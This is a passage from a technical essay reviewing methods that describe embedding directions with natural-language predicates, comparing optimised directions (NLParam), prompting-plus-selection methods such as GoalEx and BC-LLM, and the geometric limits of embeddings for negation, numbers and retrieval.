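They generated descriptions for 100 neurons from a network trained on Yelp restaurant reviews. To measure fidelity, which is how closely a description's denotation matches a neuron's behaviour, they had GPT-4o-mini apply each description to 100 texts that activated the neuron strongly and 100 that activated it weakly. The F1 score measures how well the answers separated the two groups.

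Their standard prompt gave GPT-4o ten strongly activating texts and ten weakly activating ones in separate lists. They ran it three times with different texts and kept the description with the highest F1. They then varied one part of this procedure at a time.

| Change to the standard procedure | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| One sorted list with activations | −0.06 |
| One candidate instead of three | −0.04 |
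| Five candidates instead of three | +0.01 |
| 10 example texts instead of 20 | −0.03 |
| 50 example texts instead of 20 | None |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | −0.03, not significant |
| Temperature of 0 or 1 instead of 0.7 | −0.01, not significant |

Zhong and colleagues use the sorted list, which did worst. Two separate lists are probably better for their method too, but the size of the gain is uncertain, partly because the F1 test measures how well a description separates strongly activating texts from weakly activating ones, which is exactly the contrast that the two-list prompt presents. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may handle a sorted list better or benefit more from step-by-step reasoning.

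Using two lists also requires choosing a cutoff. Movva and colleagues normally took their positive examples from the top tenth of the texts that activated a neuron. On a smaller dataset of Wikipedia articles, this gave descriptions that were too specific, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a neuron that responded to European leaders in general. They widened the range to the top fifth for the Wikipedia articles and to the top half for congressional bills. Using only the highest-scoring texts also made the descriptions narrower.

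A more basic problem with the original prompt may be that its examples are a uniform random sample. If sports articles make up 5 per cent of a corpus, a sample of 20 texts has a 36 per cent chance of containing none. The language model would then have to explain the order of 20 texts on other subjects. Movva and colleagues avoid this by sampling only texts that activate the neuron. An optimised direction has a non-zero dot product with nearly every text, so the equivalent would be to take some examples from the top of the ranking. The correlation would still have to be computed on a uniform random sample of the corpus.

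The tests also show why generating several candidates is worthwhile. Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 neurons, and the median F1 was 0.79 for the best description and 0.53 for the worst. One neuron's best description was about disputes over billing or refunds, and its worst was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem or complaint. The best description predicted a review's star rating to some extent, while the worst had almost no relation to it.

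Most users would generate fewer than ten candidates, and the worst of ten is unusually bad compared with a typical single description. When Movva and colleagues used one unchecked description per neuron on congressional speeches, 14 of the 20 descriptions significantly predicted the speaker's party, compared with 15 when they chose the best of three.

### Naming a direction after the nearest phrase

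All of this takes thousands of calls to a language model. An alternative that needs much less computation is to write a long list of phrases in advance, embed them once, and name each direction after the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with it. With 20,000 phrases and 1,000 entries per embedding, naming a direction takes about 20 million multiplications and no language-model calls.

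Two papers do this for images, using CLIP, a model that gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted a short list of visual attributes that could distinguish many classes. They had GPT-3 write a large pool of attributes, then trained a small set of vectors by gradient descent to classify the images. They replaced each vector in turn with the nearest unused attribute, then trained a new classifier on the cosines between the embeddings of the images and the chosen attributes.

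With 32 attributes, this classifier sorted birds into 200 species with 60 per cent accuracy. Choosing 32 attributes from the pool at random gave 41 per cent, so the optimised vectors helped in choosing attributes.

A trained vector can be far from the embedding of any phrase, so the nearest phrase may be a poor substitute. Yan and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average attribute embedding relative to how widely the embeddings spread in that direction. With 32 attributes, the penalty raised accuracy from 56 to 60 per cent, but with 8 or 16 it slightly worsened the results.

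Directions in a text-embedding space would probably have the same problem. The term m in the gradient subtracts whatever a cluster has in common with the rest of the corpus, but nothing is subtracted from the embedding of an ordinary phrase. Discretisation doesn't need the direction to be near any phrase, since it uses only the direction's ranking of the texts.

The other paper, *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and named each of its directions after the closest of 20,000 common English words. In a user study, people looked at the images that activated a direction most and judged whether the images had something in common and whether the name fitted. The names were generally good when the cosine between the direction and the word was high. When it was low, the images often had no common theme, so a low cosine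 gives some warning of a bad name.

Some directions had a clear theme but a poor name, partly because of the word list. Two directions, one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges, were both named "bridges". When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each direction got the right name. When they removed the word for bridges, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. A language model that saw the images could have proposed "shows a suspension bridge" even if nobody had listed it. A language model could also propose a predicate like "requesting graphic design prompts", which few people would think to put on a general list.

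Neither method replaces the cosine with a yes/no answer, so a name can be wrong without making the classifier any worse. Yan and colleagues found that 512 random strings of words classified birds as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3. Their explanation is that the embeddings of random phrases are nearly at right angles to one another, so 512 of them preserve almost everything in an embedding with about that many dimensions. With 64, the random strings did much worse. In the method of Zhong and colleagues, the wording affects the fit because a language model applies the words to each text and the statistical model is fitted to its answers.

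The two approaches could be combined by taking the language model's suggestions and adding the phrases nearest to the direction. Each added phrase would need a denotation for every text, but the correlation would then show whether the phrase described the direction or only lay close to it.

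## Does optimising a direction find better predicates than prompting alone?

In the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues built for their method, optimising directions produces much better predicates than a plain prompt. However, the plain prompt is a weak baseline because it keeps the first predicates the language model generates. Prompting followed by careful selection does nearly as well at clustering. All these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

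### A benchmark with known answers

The benchmark uses datasets where the right predicates are known in advance, so it can measure how many a method recovers. For clustering, it uses five corpora with human topic labels: AG News (4 topics), New York Times articles (9), DBPedia (14), Wikipedia articles (15) and summaries of bills in the US Congress (21). Each label becomes a reference predicate such as "has a topic of sports", and each method gets 2,048 texts per corpus.

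The other tasks are synthetic. Zhong and colleagues took New York Times articles labelled by topic and location and translated them into Spanish, French and German, which made language a third attribute. Four topics, four locations and four languages give twelve reference predicates. In the classification task, each class combines a topic, a location and a language, such as articles in English about sports in Japan. There are 20 such classes and 5,000 articles.

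In the main time series, the weight of each of the twelve predicates follows a sine wave, and each wave peaks at a different moment. At each of 2,048 moments, an article is drawn from the distribution those weights define. Three simpler series vary only the topic, the location or the language. The data therefore come from the same family of models that the method fits, so this is a fair test of the optimiser but weak evidence about real trends.

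Each learned predicate must be matched to a reference before it can be scored. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap, where a pair's overlap is the number of texts that both predicates are true of. A pair's F1 is twice its overlap divided by the sum of the two predicates' sizes. On DBPedia, for example, the reference "artist" covers 7 per cent of the texts and the learned predicate "music" covers 12 per cent. Their F1 is 0.37, so "music" is true of only about half the "artist" texts.

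The second score, surface similarity, does not use the texts. GPT-4 compares the two phrases and gives 1 if they mean the same, 0.5 if they are related and 0 otherwise. This score is coarse and less informative than F1. For example, "sports" is an almost perfect substitute for "athlete" on DBPedia, with an F1 of 0.98, but its surface similarity is 0.5, the same as for "music" and "artist".

Besides GPT-3.5 Turbo and Flan-T5 XL, the benchmark runs used an embedding model called Instructor-xl. Each score is an average over the five seeds.

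### What the directions and the refinement contribute

Zhong and colleagues compared the full method with three reduced versions. "No refinement" stops after putting the first set of directions into words. "No relaxation" keeps the refinement steps but has no directions, so each step tries five random suggestions from the language model instead of the five that correlate best with an optimised direction. "Prompting alone" generates predicates with the language model until there are enough, and keeps them all.

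| Average F1 | Clustering | Time series | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| No relaxation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| No refinement | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Prompting alone | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Most of the improvement over prompting comes from trying random suggestions and keeping those that lower the loss. In clustering, this raises F1 from 0.27 to 0.56, and using directions adds another 0.08. By this count, directions provide between a fifth and a third of the total gain, depending on the task.

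The gain from optimised directions in clustering is larger when measured before refinement is added, with directions alone reaching 0.53. In the other two tasks, directions without refinement improve on prompting by only 0.07, possibly because directions optimised together for classification can each mix several attributes, such as sports and Japan, that no short phrase captures. Refinement avoids some of this by optimising one direction while the other predicates stay in words.

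The benefit of directions also varies between corpora.

| Clustering F1 | AG News | New York Times | DBPedia | Wikipedia | Bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 4 | 9 | 14 | 15 | 21 |
| Full method | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| No relaxation | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Prompting alone | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The directions make no difference to F1 on AG News. It has only four broad topics, so fifty random suggestions over ten steps are probably enough to find them. On Bills, which has 21 topics, the directions raise F1 by 0.14.

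The loss also falls much faster with directions than without them. This comparison slightly favours the full method, because ranking candidates by correlation requires their denotations. If the benchmark runs tested about nine candidates per discretisation, as the WildChat run did, the version without directions tested fewer at each step. It would have been fairer to let that version test the whole pool.

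Zhong and colleagues report one-sided paired t-tests across the datasets, with p-values of 0.0005 for relaxation and 0.0002 for refinement. The tests treat the ten datasets as independent, but six of them are built from the same New York Times articles, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, the full method's F1 was at least as high as that of both reduced versions on every dataset, so the direction of the effect isn't in much doubt.

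### Checks on the embeddings and the time order

The choice of embedding matters too. With a second neural embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, the average was 0.60 in clustering, 0.61 in time series and 0.73 in classification. The clustering average fell by 0.04, half of what the directions had added. One-hot embeddings gave 0.50 in clustering, below the 0.56 from random suggestions with no direction. A direction from a bad embedding space can therefore be worse than using no direction, because it steers the method towards the wrong candidates.

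Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the texts given to the time-series model, which removes any trend but leaves the same articles in the corpus. Average F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.47, so the method uses the order of the texts. A model that is shown some articles and asked for topics doesn't have this information unless the prompt includes the dates.

### Prompting with a better selection step

*Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) had already introduced a fairer baseline than the plain prompt. Its method, GoalEx, clusters texts in three stages, using prompts and a selection step but no gradient.

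1. A language model reads a sample of the corpus and the user's goal, and suggests about eight descriptions of possible clusters. Repeating this with other samples gives a pool of 30 to 50.
2. A second model decides, for every text and every description, whether the description is true of the text.
3. An integer program chooses K descriptions so that each text fits, as nearly as possible, exactly one of them.

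An integer program is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each description j has an unknown sⱼ, equal to 1 if the program selects it and 0 if not, and these must add up to K. For each text x, let mₓ be the number of selected descriptions that are true of it. The penalty for x is 1 if mₓ is 0, and λ(mₓ − 1) otherwise, where λ is usually 0.5.

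That penalty has a kink at mₓ = 1, so it isn't linear. Wang and colleagues get round this by adding another unknown aₓ for each text and minimising the sum of the aₓ, subject to

aₓ ≥ 1 − mₓ and aₓ ≥ λ(mₓ − 1).

Minimising lowers each aₓ to the larger of the two right-hand sides, which is the penalty. The problem is hard in the worst case, but standard software finds good solutions in practice.

Suppose that 60 of 100 texts are about science, including 30 about biology, and the other 40 are about sports. The user wants two clusters. "Science" and "sports" cover every text once, for a penalty of 0. "Biology" and "sports" miss 30 texts, for a penalty of 30. "Science" and "biology" miss the 40 sports texts and cover 30 texts twice, for a penalty of 40 + 15 = 55.

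GoalEx averaged 0.62 on the clustering benchmark, against 0.64 for the optimised directions. The two tied on AG News, GoalEx led on DBPedia (0.75 to 0.68), and the directions led by 0.02 on both the New York Times and Wikipedia. The largest difference was on Bills, where GoalEx scored 0.33 and the directions 0.45. Without Bills, GoalEx would have a slightly higher average. A small candidate pool may explain the gap on Bills, because choosing 21 descriptions from a pool of 30, the usual size in the GoalEx paper, leaves little room for selection.

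For clustering, there is no clear evidence that optimising a direction finds better predicates than prompting plus selection. The 2024 method has the advantage that it also works for other models. The rule that every text should fit exactly one description makes sense for clusters, but not for trends or classifier features, where several predicates should be true of the same text.

K-means averaged 0.65 on the same corpora, slightly better than either method, but it produces no descriptions. An LDA-style topic model scored only 0.43. The directions therefore give clusters about as accurate as K-means does, and each cluster has a readable rule for membership.

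All five clustering corpora are labelled by topic, which suits text embeddings. Wang and colleagues also made a corpus of 1,024 texts that could be sorted by topic, language or writing style, with four values of each. K-means on Instructor embeddings scored 0.77 for topic but only 0.25, no better than chance, for both language and style, even though the embedding model was given the goal as an instruction. GoalEx scored 0.98 for topic, 0.97 for language and 0.31 for style. Switching to GPT-4 as the proposer and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge raised its style score to 0.45.

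The embedding still contains some information about language, since the 2024 method reached 0.62 on the time series in which only the language varied. In that task, the changes over time indicated what to look for. Clustering has no such signal, so it tends to group texts by whichever differences dominate the embedding space, whereas a prompt can name the property the user cares about.

### Results on real data

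Zhong and colleagues also tried their method on problems without known answers. They split each of their six clusters of WildChat queries into four. Many of the resulting subclusters are specific and useful, such as one for debugging help, but others are repetitive. Writing dialogue for fictional characters appears under both screenplay writing and text editing, and the same query about a teenager called Jane illustrates both. Summarising information appears under requests for feedback, where it doesn't belong.

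The time-series model, run on 1,000 queries, showed that requests for stories based on a given prompt made up a growing share of the queries. In the comparison with Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B did better on open-ended or thought-provoking questions and worse on technical questions and queries containing code. The maintainers of Chatbot Arena, the site that collected the preferences, had reached much the same conclusion by hand.

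Another application used the method to find what makes images memorable, working from their captions. Tranquil scenes were less memorable and emotional expressions more so, in line with earlier research. In a simulation, a social platform promoted posts in a way that gradually drove away its liberal users. The planted trends were that posts became more conservative, more political and less engaging. The method reported more patriotic posts, more posts championing specific policies and fewer questions to the audience. The paper says these predicates recover the planted trends exactly, which overstates the match because patriotism is only a rough proxy for conservatism.

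These examples show that the output is usually sensible. They are weaker evidence that the method discovers anything new, because most of the findings matched earlier work or had been planted. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they only looked over the outputs of their method and the classical methods, and did not measure which were more useful. They also say that the algorithm is slow, produces redundant predicates and gives users poor control over the results, and they advise against using it outside research.

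### Searching over words without a gradient

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes BC-LLM, a method that also replaces one predicate at a time but doesn't use a direction. It searches for a few yes/no questions that predict a label, such as whether a patient will return to hospital. First, a language model writes keyphrases for each text. Each step of the search then removes one question and fits a regression on half the data, predicting the label from the keyphrases and the remaining questions. The language model is given the most predictive keyphrases and suggests new questions.

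The regression has the same purpose as an optimised direction. It uses far more texts than a prompt could hold and finds what the other questions leave unexplained. Its result is already in words, so it needs no translation, but the regression can only find patterns that the keyphrases mention.

BC-LLM then compares each new question with the old one on the other half of the data. A question that predicts better is likely to replace the old one, and a slightly worse one sometimes does too, which helps the search escape a local optimum. Zhong and colleagues' refinement step never accepts a worse predicate. It also evaluates candidates on the same texts it used to find them, so it has less protection against overfitting.

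Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM with GPT-4o-mini on 37 tasks of telling related bird species apart. BC-LLM averaged 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for a single round of suggestions based on keyphrases and 54 per cent for a method that shows the language model examples that were misclassified. The confidence intervals for BC-LLM and the single round overlap. In predicting hospital readmissions with GPT-4o, BC-LLM reached an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the hospital's existing model and 0.59 for a single round. The study did not compare BC-LLM with optimised directions.

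The most recent version of this idea is *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026), which keeps ten complete hypotheses in words. A language model repeatedly rewrites each one after seeing its errors on a batch of ten examples. For classification, each extra error divides a hypothesis's likelihood by 19, so a rewrite that makes one more error than the original has a 5 per cent chance of replacing it. A rewrite that makes no more errors always replaces the original. A second variant also weights each hypothesis by how well it fits recent data, and replaces poor hypotheses with copies of good ones.

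In one task, the hidden rule was that four numbers had an even sum. The older method, which accepts every rewrite, averaged 87 per cent accuracy in a single run, while the weighted variant reached 100 per cent on all three seeds. In a separate test of the unweighted variant, accepting every rewrite reduced accuracy from 97 to 75 per cent. Checking suggestions against data matters a great deal whatever method produces them, as in the 2024 benchmark.

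However, Zhang and colleagues used only Llama-3-70B and seven small synthetic tasks with 100 training examples each. Their method took about 15 times as long as a single run. None of the tasks involved finding several predicates in a corpus of ordinary text, so the results can't be compared with those for optimised directions.

### Has prompting caught up?

Movva and colleagues came closest to rerunning the 2024 algorithm, which later papers call NLParam, with a stronger proposer. They used GPT-4o to propose predicates and GPT-4o-mini to compute denotations. They compared NLParam with HypoGeniC, a prompting method that shows a language model labelled examples, scores its hypotheses and asks for new ones based on the examples they get wrong.

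The tasks differed from those in the original benchmark. A text was labelled 1 if it belonged to any of the five or fifteen most common narrow topics in the corpus, such as episodes of *The Simpsons*. Each method had to recover those topics from the label.

| F1 | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

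NLParam and HypoGeniC both did badly, and a sparse autoencoder beat them easily. For NLParam, part of the problem may be that a single yes/no label does little to make the directions separate the topics. On three real datasets, 24 of NLParam's 60 predicates were significant predictors, compared with 20 of HypoGeniC's. This advantage is small, and HypoGeniC used a weaker proposer, GPT-4o-mini. On congressional speeches, HypoGeniC cost $11 and took under ten hours, while NLParam cost $70 and took fifteen.

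A newer comparison, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026), does not include NLParam. It planted differences between two sets of congressional bills and tested how well each method recovered three of them, all within social policy. The better of two direct prompts reached an F1 of 0.41 when the social-policy bills were evenly spread, but only 0.08 when they made up a small share of one set. The best statistical method scored 0.53 in both cases. It took as input which bills were about social policy and selected from a fixed set of sparse-autoencoder features. Prompting still seems to struggle when the relevant texts are rare, but this isn't evidence for gradient descent on directions, because those features had not been optimised for the task.

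Nobody appears to have rerun the 2024 benchmark with current models, so we don't know whether prompting has caught up on it. Better models should help every version of the method, because all of them use a language model to suggest predicates and most also use one to test them. But the gap between optimising and prompting alone would probably shrink, because prompts can now hold more text. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given a small sample of each corpus, whereas all 2,048 AG News items come to perhaps 100,000 tokens and fit into one prompt today.

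The most useful comparison would test the full method against the version without directions, using the same number of language-model calls for each. If a current model's random suggestions were good enough, the 0.05 to 0.08 gain from the directions could disappear. The comparison would also need new corpora, because a current model could probably list the four AG News categories without being given any articles.

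## What can a predicate express that a direction cannot?

Zhong and colleagues call their direction a continuous relaxation of a predicate. In optimisation, "relaxation" usually has a stricter meaning: a problem that keeps every original solution at its original loss and adds new ones, so its best loss can't be higher than the original's. The integer program in GoalEx has a relaxation of this kind, in which each sⱼ may take any value from 0 to 1. If the best fractional solution had a penalty of 30 and we had already found a whole-number solution with a penalty of 31, further searching could lower the penalty by at most 1.

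Directions give no such bound, because the set of directions doesn't include the predicates. "Is about sports" assigns 1, 1, 0 and 0 to the football report, the footballer's trial, the court ruling and the election, and no unit vector in the plane has those four dot products. Either a predicate or a direction can therefore have the lower loss, depending on the weight.

| Weight | Loss of the best direction | Loss of the best predicate |
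|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.6940 | 0.6932 |

At a weight of 2, the direction does better than the predicate because its dot product with the election text is negative. At a weight of 10, the best direction gives both sports texts 0.95 and the court ruling 0.32. This gap of 0.63 is smaller than the predicate's gap of 1, so the ruling keeps slightly more probability than it does under the predicate.

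"Surrogate" would be a more accurate word. It means a function that is easier to optimise and that, with luck, has its best point in a similar place. A high relaxed loss doesn't rule out a good predicate, so a user can't rely on it to decide when to stop searching.

### Graded scores instead of yes and no

Dot products are graded, so a larger weight magnifies the differences among sports texts as well as the useful gap between sports and everything else. A rough calculation shows the cost. Suppose 200 of 2,048 texts are about sports, with dot products spread normally around 0.8, while the rest are spread around 0.3. Let both groups have a standard deviation σ. Compared with a perfect predicate at an unlimited weight, the direction's average loss on the sports texts is higher by about

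w²σ²/2 + log(1 + 9.24 exp(−0.5w)),

where 9.24 is the ratio of other texts to sports texts. The first term comes from uneven probabilities among the sports texts, and it grows with the weight. The second comes from probability that leaks to other texts, and it shrinks. With σ = 0.05, the best weight is about 10 and the extra loss is 0.19, so the direction does as well as a predicate that is true of about 240 texts. With σ = 0.1, it does only as well as a predicate that is true of about 320.

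Cosines between real embeddings may also fall in a narrow range. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts for 19 models. The table gives the averages for four of these models, along with a quantity calculated from each.

| Model | Average cosine | Typical length of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.02 | 0.99 |
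| BGE-large | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| E5-large | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.06 |

The remainder is a text's embedding minus the average embedding of all the texts. The average cosine c between random pairs of texts equals the squared length of that average embedding, so the remainder has a typical length of √(1 − c). The average embedding cancels in the formula for p(x), so texts differ in p(x) only through their remainders.

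For most models, a narrow range is mostly a difference in scale that a larger weight can correct. With E5-large, the gaps between texts are about half as wide as they could be, and a weight 1.8 times larger compensates. Logistic regression makes that adjustment automatically. In the time-series model, the adjustment increases the penalty, which grows with the square of the weights' jumps and would be 3.3 times larger for the same trend. In clustering, the weight is fixed, so the user would have to raise it.

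Parupudi drew the pairs from seven datasets on different subjects. Texts within one corpus resemble each other more than texts on different subjects do. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the average cosine between invoices was 0.3 to 0.5 even for SBERT, a model trained to compare sentences.

GPT-2 has a worse problem than a narrow range of cosines, because 41 per cent of the variance in its embeddings lies along a single coordinate. Across the nine models with concentrated variance, removing the ten dominant directions raised the average rank correlation between cosines and human labels from 0.32 to 0.42. E5-large has high cosines, but its variance isn't concentrated in this way. Zhong and colleagues mention the last-layer activations of a neural network as a possible embedding, though they used models trained to produce embeddings. The raw activations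 of an ordinary language model would often be a poor choice.

### A flat boundary

Turning a direction into a yes/no answer requires a threshold. The texts that score above the threshold lie on one side of a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. A predicate can instead divide the texts in any way that words can describe, such as "is about sports or in Spanish, but not both".

Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding records whether a text is about sports or politics, and the second records its language.

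| Text | Embedding | True of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sports, in English | (0.71, −0.71) | Yes |
| Politics, in Spanish | (−0.71, 0.71) | Yes |
| Sports, in Spanish | (0.71, 0.71) | No |
| Politics, in English | (−0.71, −0.71) | No |

The four texts form a square, with the two "yes" texts at opposite corners. For any direction, the dot products of two opposite corners add up to zero. If both "yes" texts had dot products above a threshold t, those dot products would add up to more than 2t, so t would have to be negative. If both "no" texts had dot products below t, those would add up to less than 2t, so t would have to be positive. Since t can't be both negative and positive, no threshold separates the "yes" texts from the "no" texts.

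Gradient descent can't find a useful direction here either, because the average embedding of the "yes" texts is zero, the same as the average of all four. A predicate true of exactly the two "yes" texts can bring the loss down to log 2, or 0.69, while the lowest loss a direction can reach is log 4, or 1.39, with a weight of zero. A language model might still suggest the right phrase, but the phrase would rank badly because its correlation with the dot products would be zero for every direction.

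An ordinary "or" is easier for a direction to express. The dot product with the direction (0.71, 0.71) is 1 for the Spanish sports text, 0 for the English sports and Spanish politics texts, and −1 for the English politics text. A threshold of −0.5 separates the English politics text from the other three, and the predicate "is about sports or in Spanish" has a correlation of 0.82 with these dot products.

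Using several directions doesn't bend the boundary in a model that adds up their scores. If two directions have weights w₁ and w₂, the total is

w₁(u₁ · e) + w₂(u₂ · e) = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂) · e,

which is again the dot product with a single vector. In a classification model with two classes, any number of directions can therefore achieve exactly what one can. Zhong and colleagues used three predicates to compare Llama-3-70B with Claude 3 Opus. Three predicates can split the queries into eight groups, but when three directions are optimised together, the loss gives them no reason to represent three different concepts. This may be why NLParam struggled to recover several topics from a single yes/no label. Refinement, which optimises one direction at a time, avoids the problem.

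### Counting the possible divisions

There are 16 ways to label four texts with yes or no, and in the example a direction with a threshold can produce 14 of them. The exceptions are "sports or Spanish, but not both" and its opposite. The count is also 14 for any four points in the plane if no three lie on a line.

Thomas Cover published the general formula in 1965. For N points in d dimensions, with no d + 1 of them on a common hyperplane, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can produce is

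2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in the plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

A hyperplane can produce every labelling of N texts when N is at most d + 1, so a direction in 768 dimensions can divide up to 769 texts in any way. For 2,048 texts, it can produce about 10⁵⁸⁷ of the 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ possible labellings, or roughly 5 in every 10³⁰. With 1,536 dimensions, as in the OpenAI model that Movva and colleagues used, a direction can produce practically all of those labellings.

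The count is weak evidence about whether a direction can express useful predicates. Nearly all of the labellings counted look like a series of coin tosses, and no short phrase describes them. There are only about 10²⁰ possible five-word phrases, so 10⁵⁸⁷ labellings would be more than enough to cover them if they included the right ones. Conversely, if a hyperplane can produce every labelling, a perfect fit may be memorisation.

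The formula also ignores how far the texts are from the boundary. This matters because the statistical models use the dot product itself, with no threshold, so they would need a very large weight if the "yes" and "no" texts had only slightly different dot products.

### Evidence from text retrieval

Search engines that use embeddings face a similar problem. They turn a query into a vector and return the texts that have the highest dot products with it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions are needed if every possible group of k texts out of n should be the top k for some query. They required each text in the group to score at least 2γ higher than every text outside it, and proved that

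d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof is a packing argument. If two queries return different groups, their vectors must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times that of a small ball, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ groups.

With a score gap of 0.2, the bound is 12 dimensions for every pair of texts in a corpus of a million, but 3,296 for every group of 1,000. For groups of 200 in a corpus of 2,048, it is 272, well below 768.

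Even so, 768 dimensions may not be enough. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) worked out what is possible when the texts can be placed freely. With 2k + 1 dimensions, every group of k texts can have some gap, however small, so five dimensions are enough for pairs. But for 2,048 texts, that construction guarantees a margin of only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. No number of dimensions allows a gap much larger than 1/√k for every group of k texts. For groups of 200, that limit is about 0.07, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible. The number of dimensions needed to get close to the largest possible gap grows only as k log(n/k), where n is the number of texts.

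These results cover every possible group, including random ones. Texts on a real topic tend to lie close together, so one direction can separate them from other texts by far more than 0.07.

Weller and colleagues also tested existing models on LIMIT, a dataset they built with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each with two correct answers. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20 per cent of the correct texts among their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 texts, the best embedding model put fewer than 60 per cent of the correct texts in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 texts and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly. A language model that reads the texts can easily evaluate the predicate "likes Hawaiian pizza".

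The geometry isn't what made LIMIT hard. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors of the texts and queries directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-text version. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the texts' embeddings fixed and optimised only the query vector. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, the optimised vectors found at least 95 per cent of the correct texts, even with a small 768-dimensional model. Models that had to produce the vector from the query's wording rarely found more than half.

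Zhong's method also optimises a vector against fixed text embeddings, so the 95 per cent is the more relevant figure. It is still optimistic, because the optimiser was given the correct texts. Most queries also had only a few correct texts, which a vector with hundreds of entries can often single out even if they have nothing in common. The clear exception was TREC-COVID, where a typical query had 529 correct texts. Predicates that are true of hundreds of texts resemble this case more than they resemble LIMIT.

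Some tasks need more than one vector per text. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of queries and texts for which single vectors must grow exponentially to rank every relevant text above every irrelevant one. If each text has several vectors, polynomial size is enough. Single-vector models also did poorly on their benchmark, ANDOR, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. It is unclear how often people would want predicates this hard to represent.

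### Properties that embeddings barely encode

If two texts have the same embedding, no direction can tell them apart, even if a predicate is true of one and false of the other. If two unit-length embeddings have cosine similarity c, they are √(2 − 2c) apart, and their dot products with a unit direction differ by at most that distance.

Negation is the best-studied case. In an example from Cao (2025), *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, one embedding model gave the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine of 0.82 with a close paraphrase and 0.94 with its own negation. In pairs of sentences that people had rated as very dissimilar, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 99 per cent of cases, which is reasonable if similarity means sharing a topic. The negation was also closer in about half of the pairs rated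 as roughly equivalent.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to the models inferring the meaning of words from the surrounding text, which tends to be similar for a statement and its negation. To address this, the paper fine-tunes the models on contrasting examples written by a language model.

Embeddings can still encode negation when the cosine is high, though. At a cosine of 0.94, a direction could separate the polar bear sentence from its negation by up to 0.35. A direction can represent negation in general only if adding "not" moves the embeddings of different sentences in a similar way. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured this in the text encoder of a model that matches images with captions. Changing "X" to "not X" moved the embedding by 0.31 of its length, and the average cosine between the movements for different concepts was 0.62. A direction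 along the part these movements share would therefore separate "X" from "not X" by about 0.24.

Cao likewise improved the handling of negation just by giving more weight to some entries of the embeddings, so the embeddings must already contain some information about negation. But both papers used single sentences or short phrases, and one "not" in a long news article presumably moves the embedding much less.

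Numbers seem harder. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer's embedding was more similar to the question's 54 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Models built on large language models averaged 56 per cent and older designs 51 per cent. The results depended on the number format. One model reached 74 per cent on numbers like 0.8, but the average for four-digit integers was 50 per cent.

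This test has the same weakness as measuring cosines between negated sentences. A direction optimised to separate large numbers from small ones might do better than the embedding of a question. Comparing numbers is also different from counting, so the results don't show whether a direction could represent "asks at least three questions".

If an embedding model misses a property and the texts with it have the same average embedding as the rest, then ē equals the average of the whole corpus. While the weight is small, m is also close to that average, so the gradient w(m − ē) is close to zero. If the embeddings capture the property weakly, labels or dates may be enough to find it, but clustering doesn't use either.

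### Why the restriction can be useful

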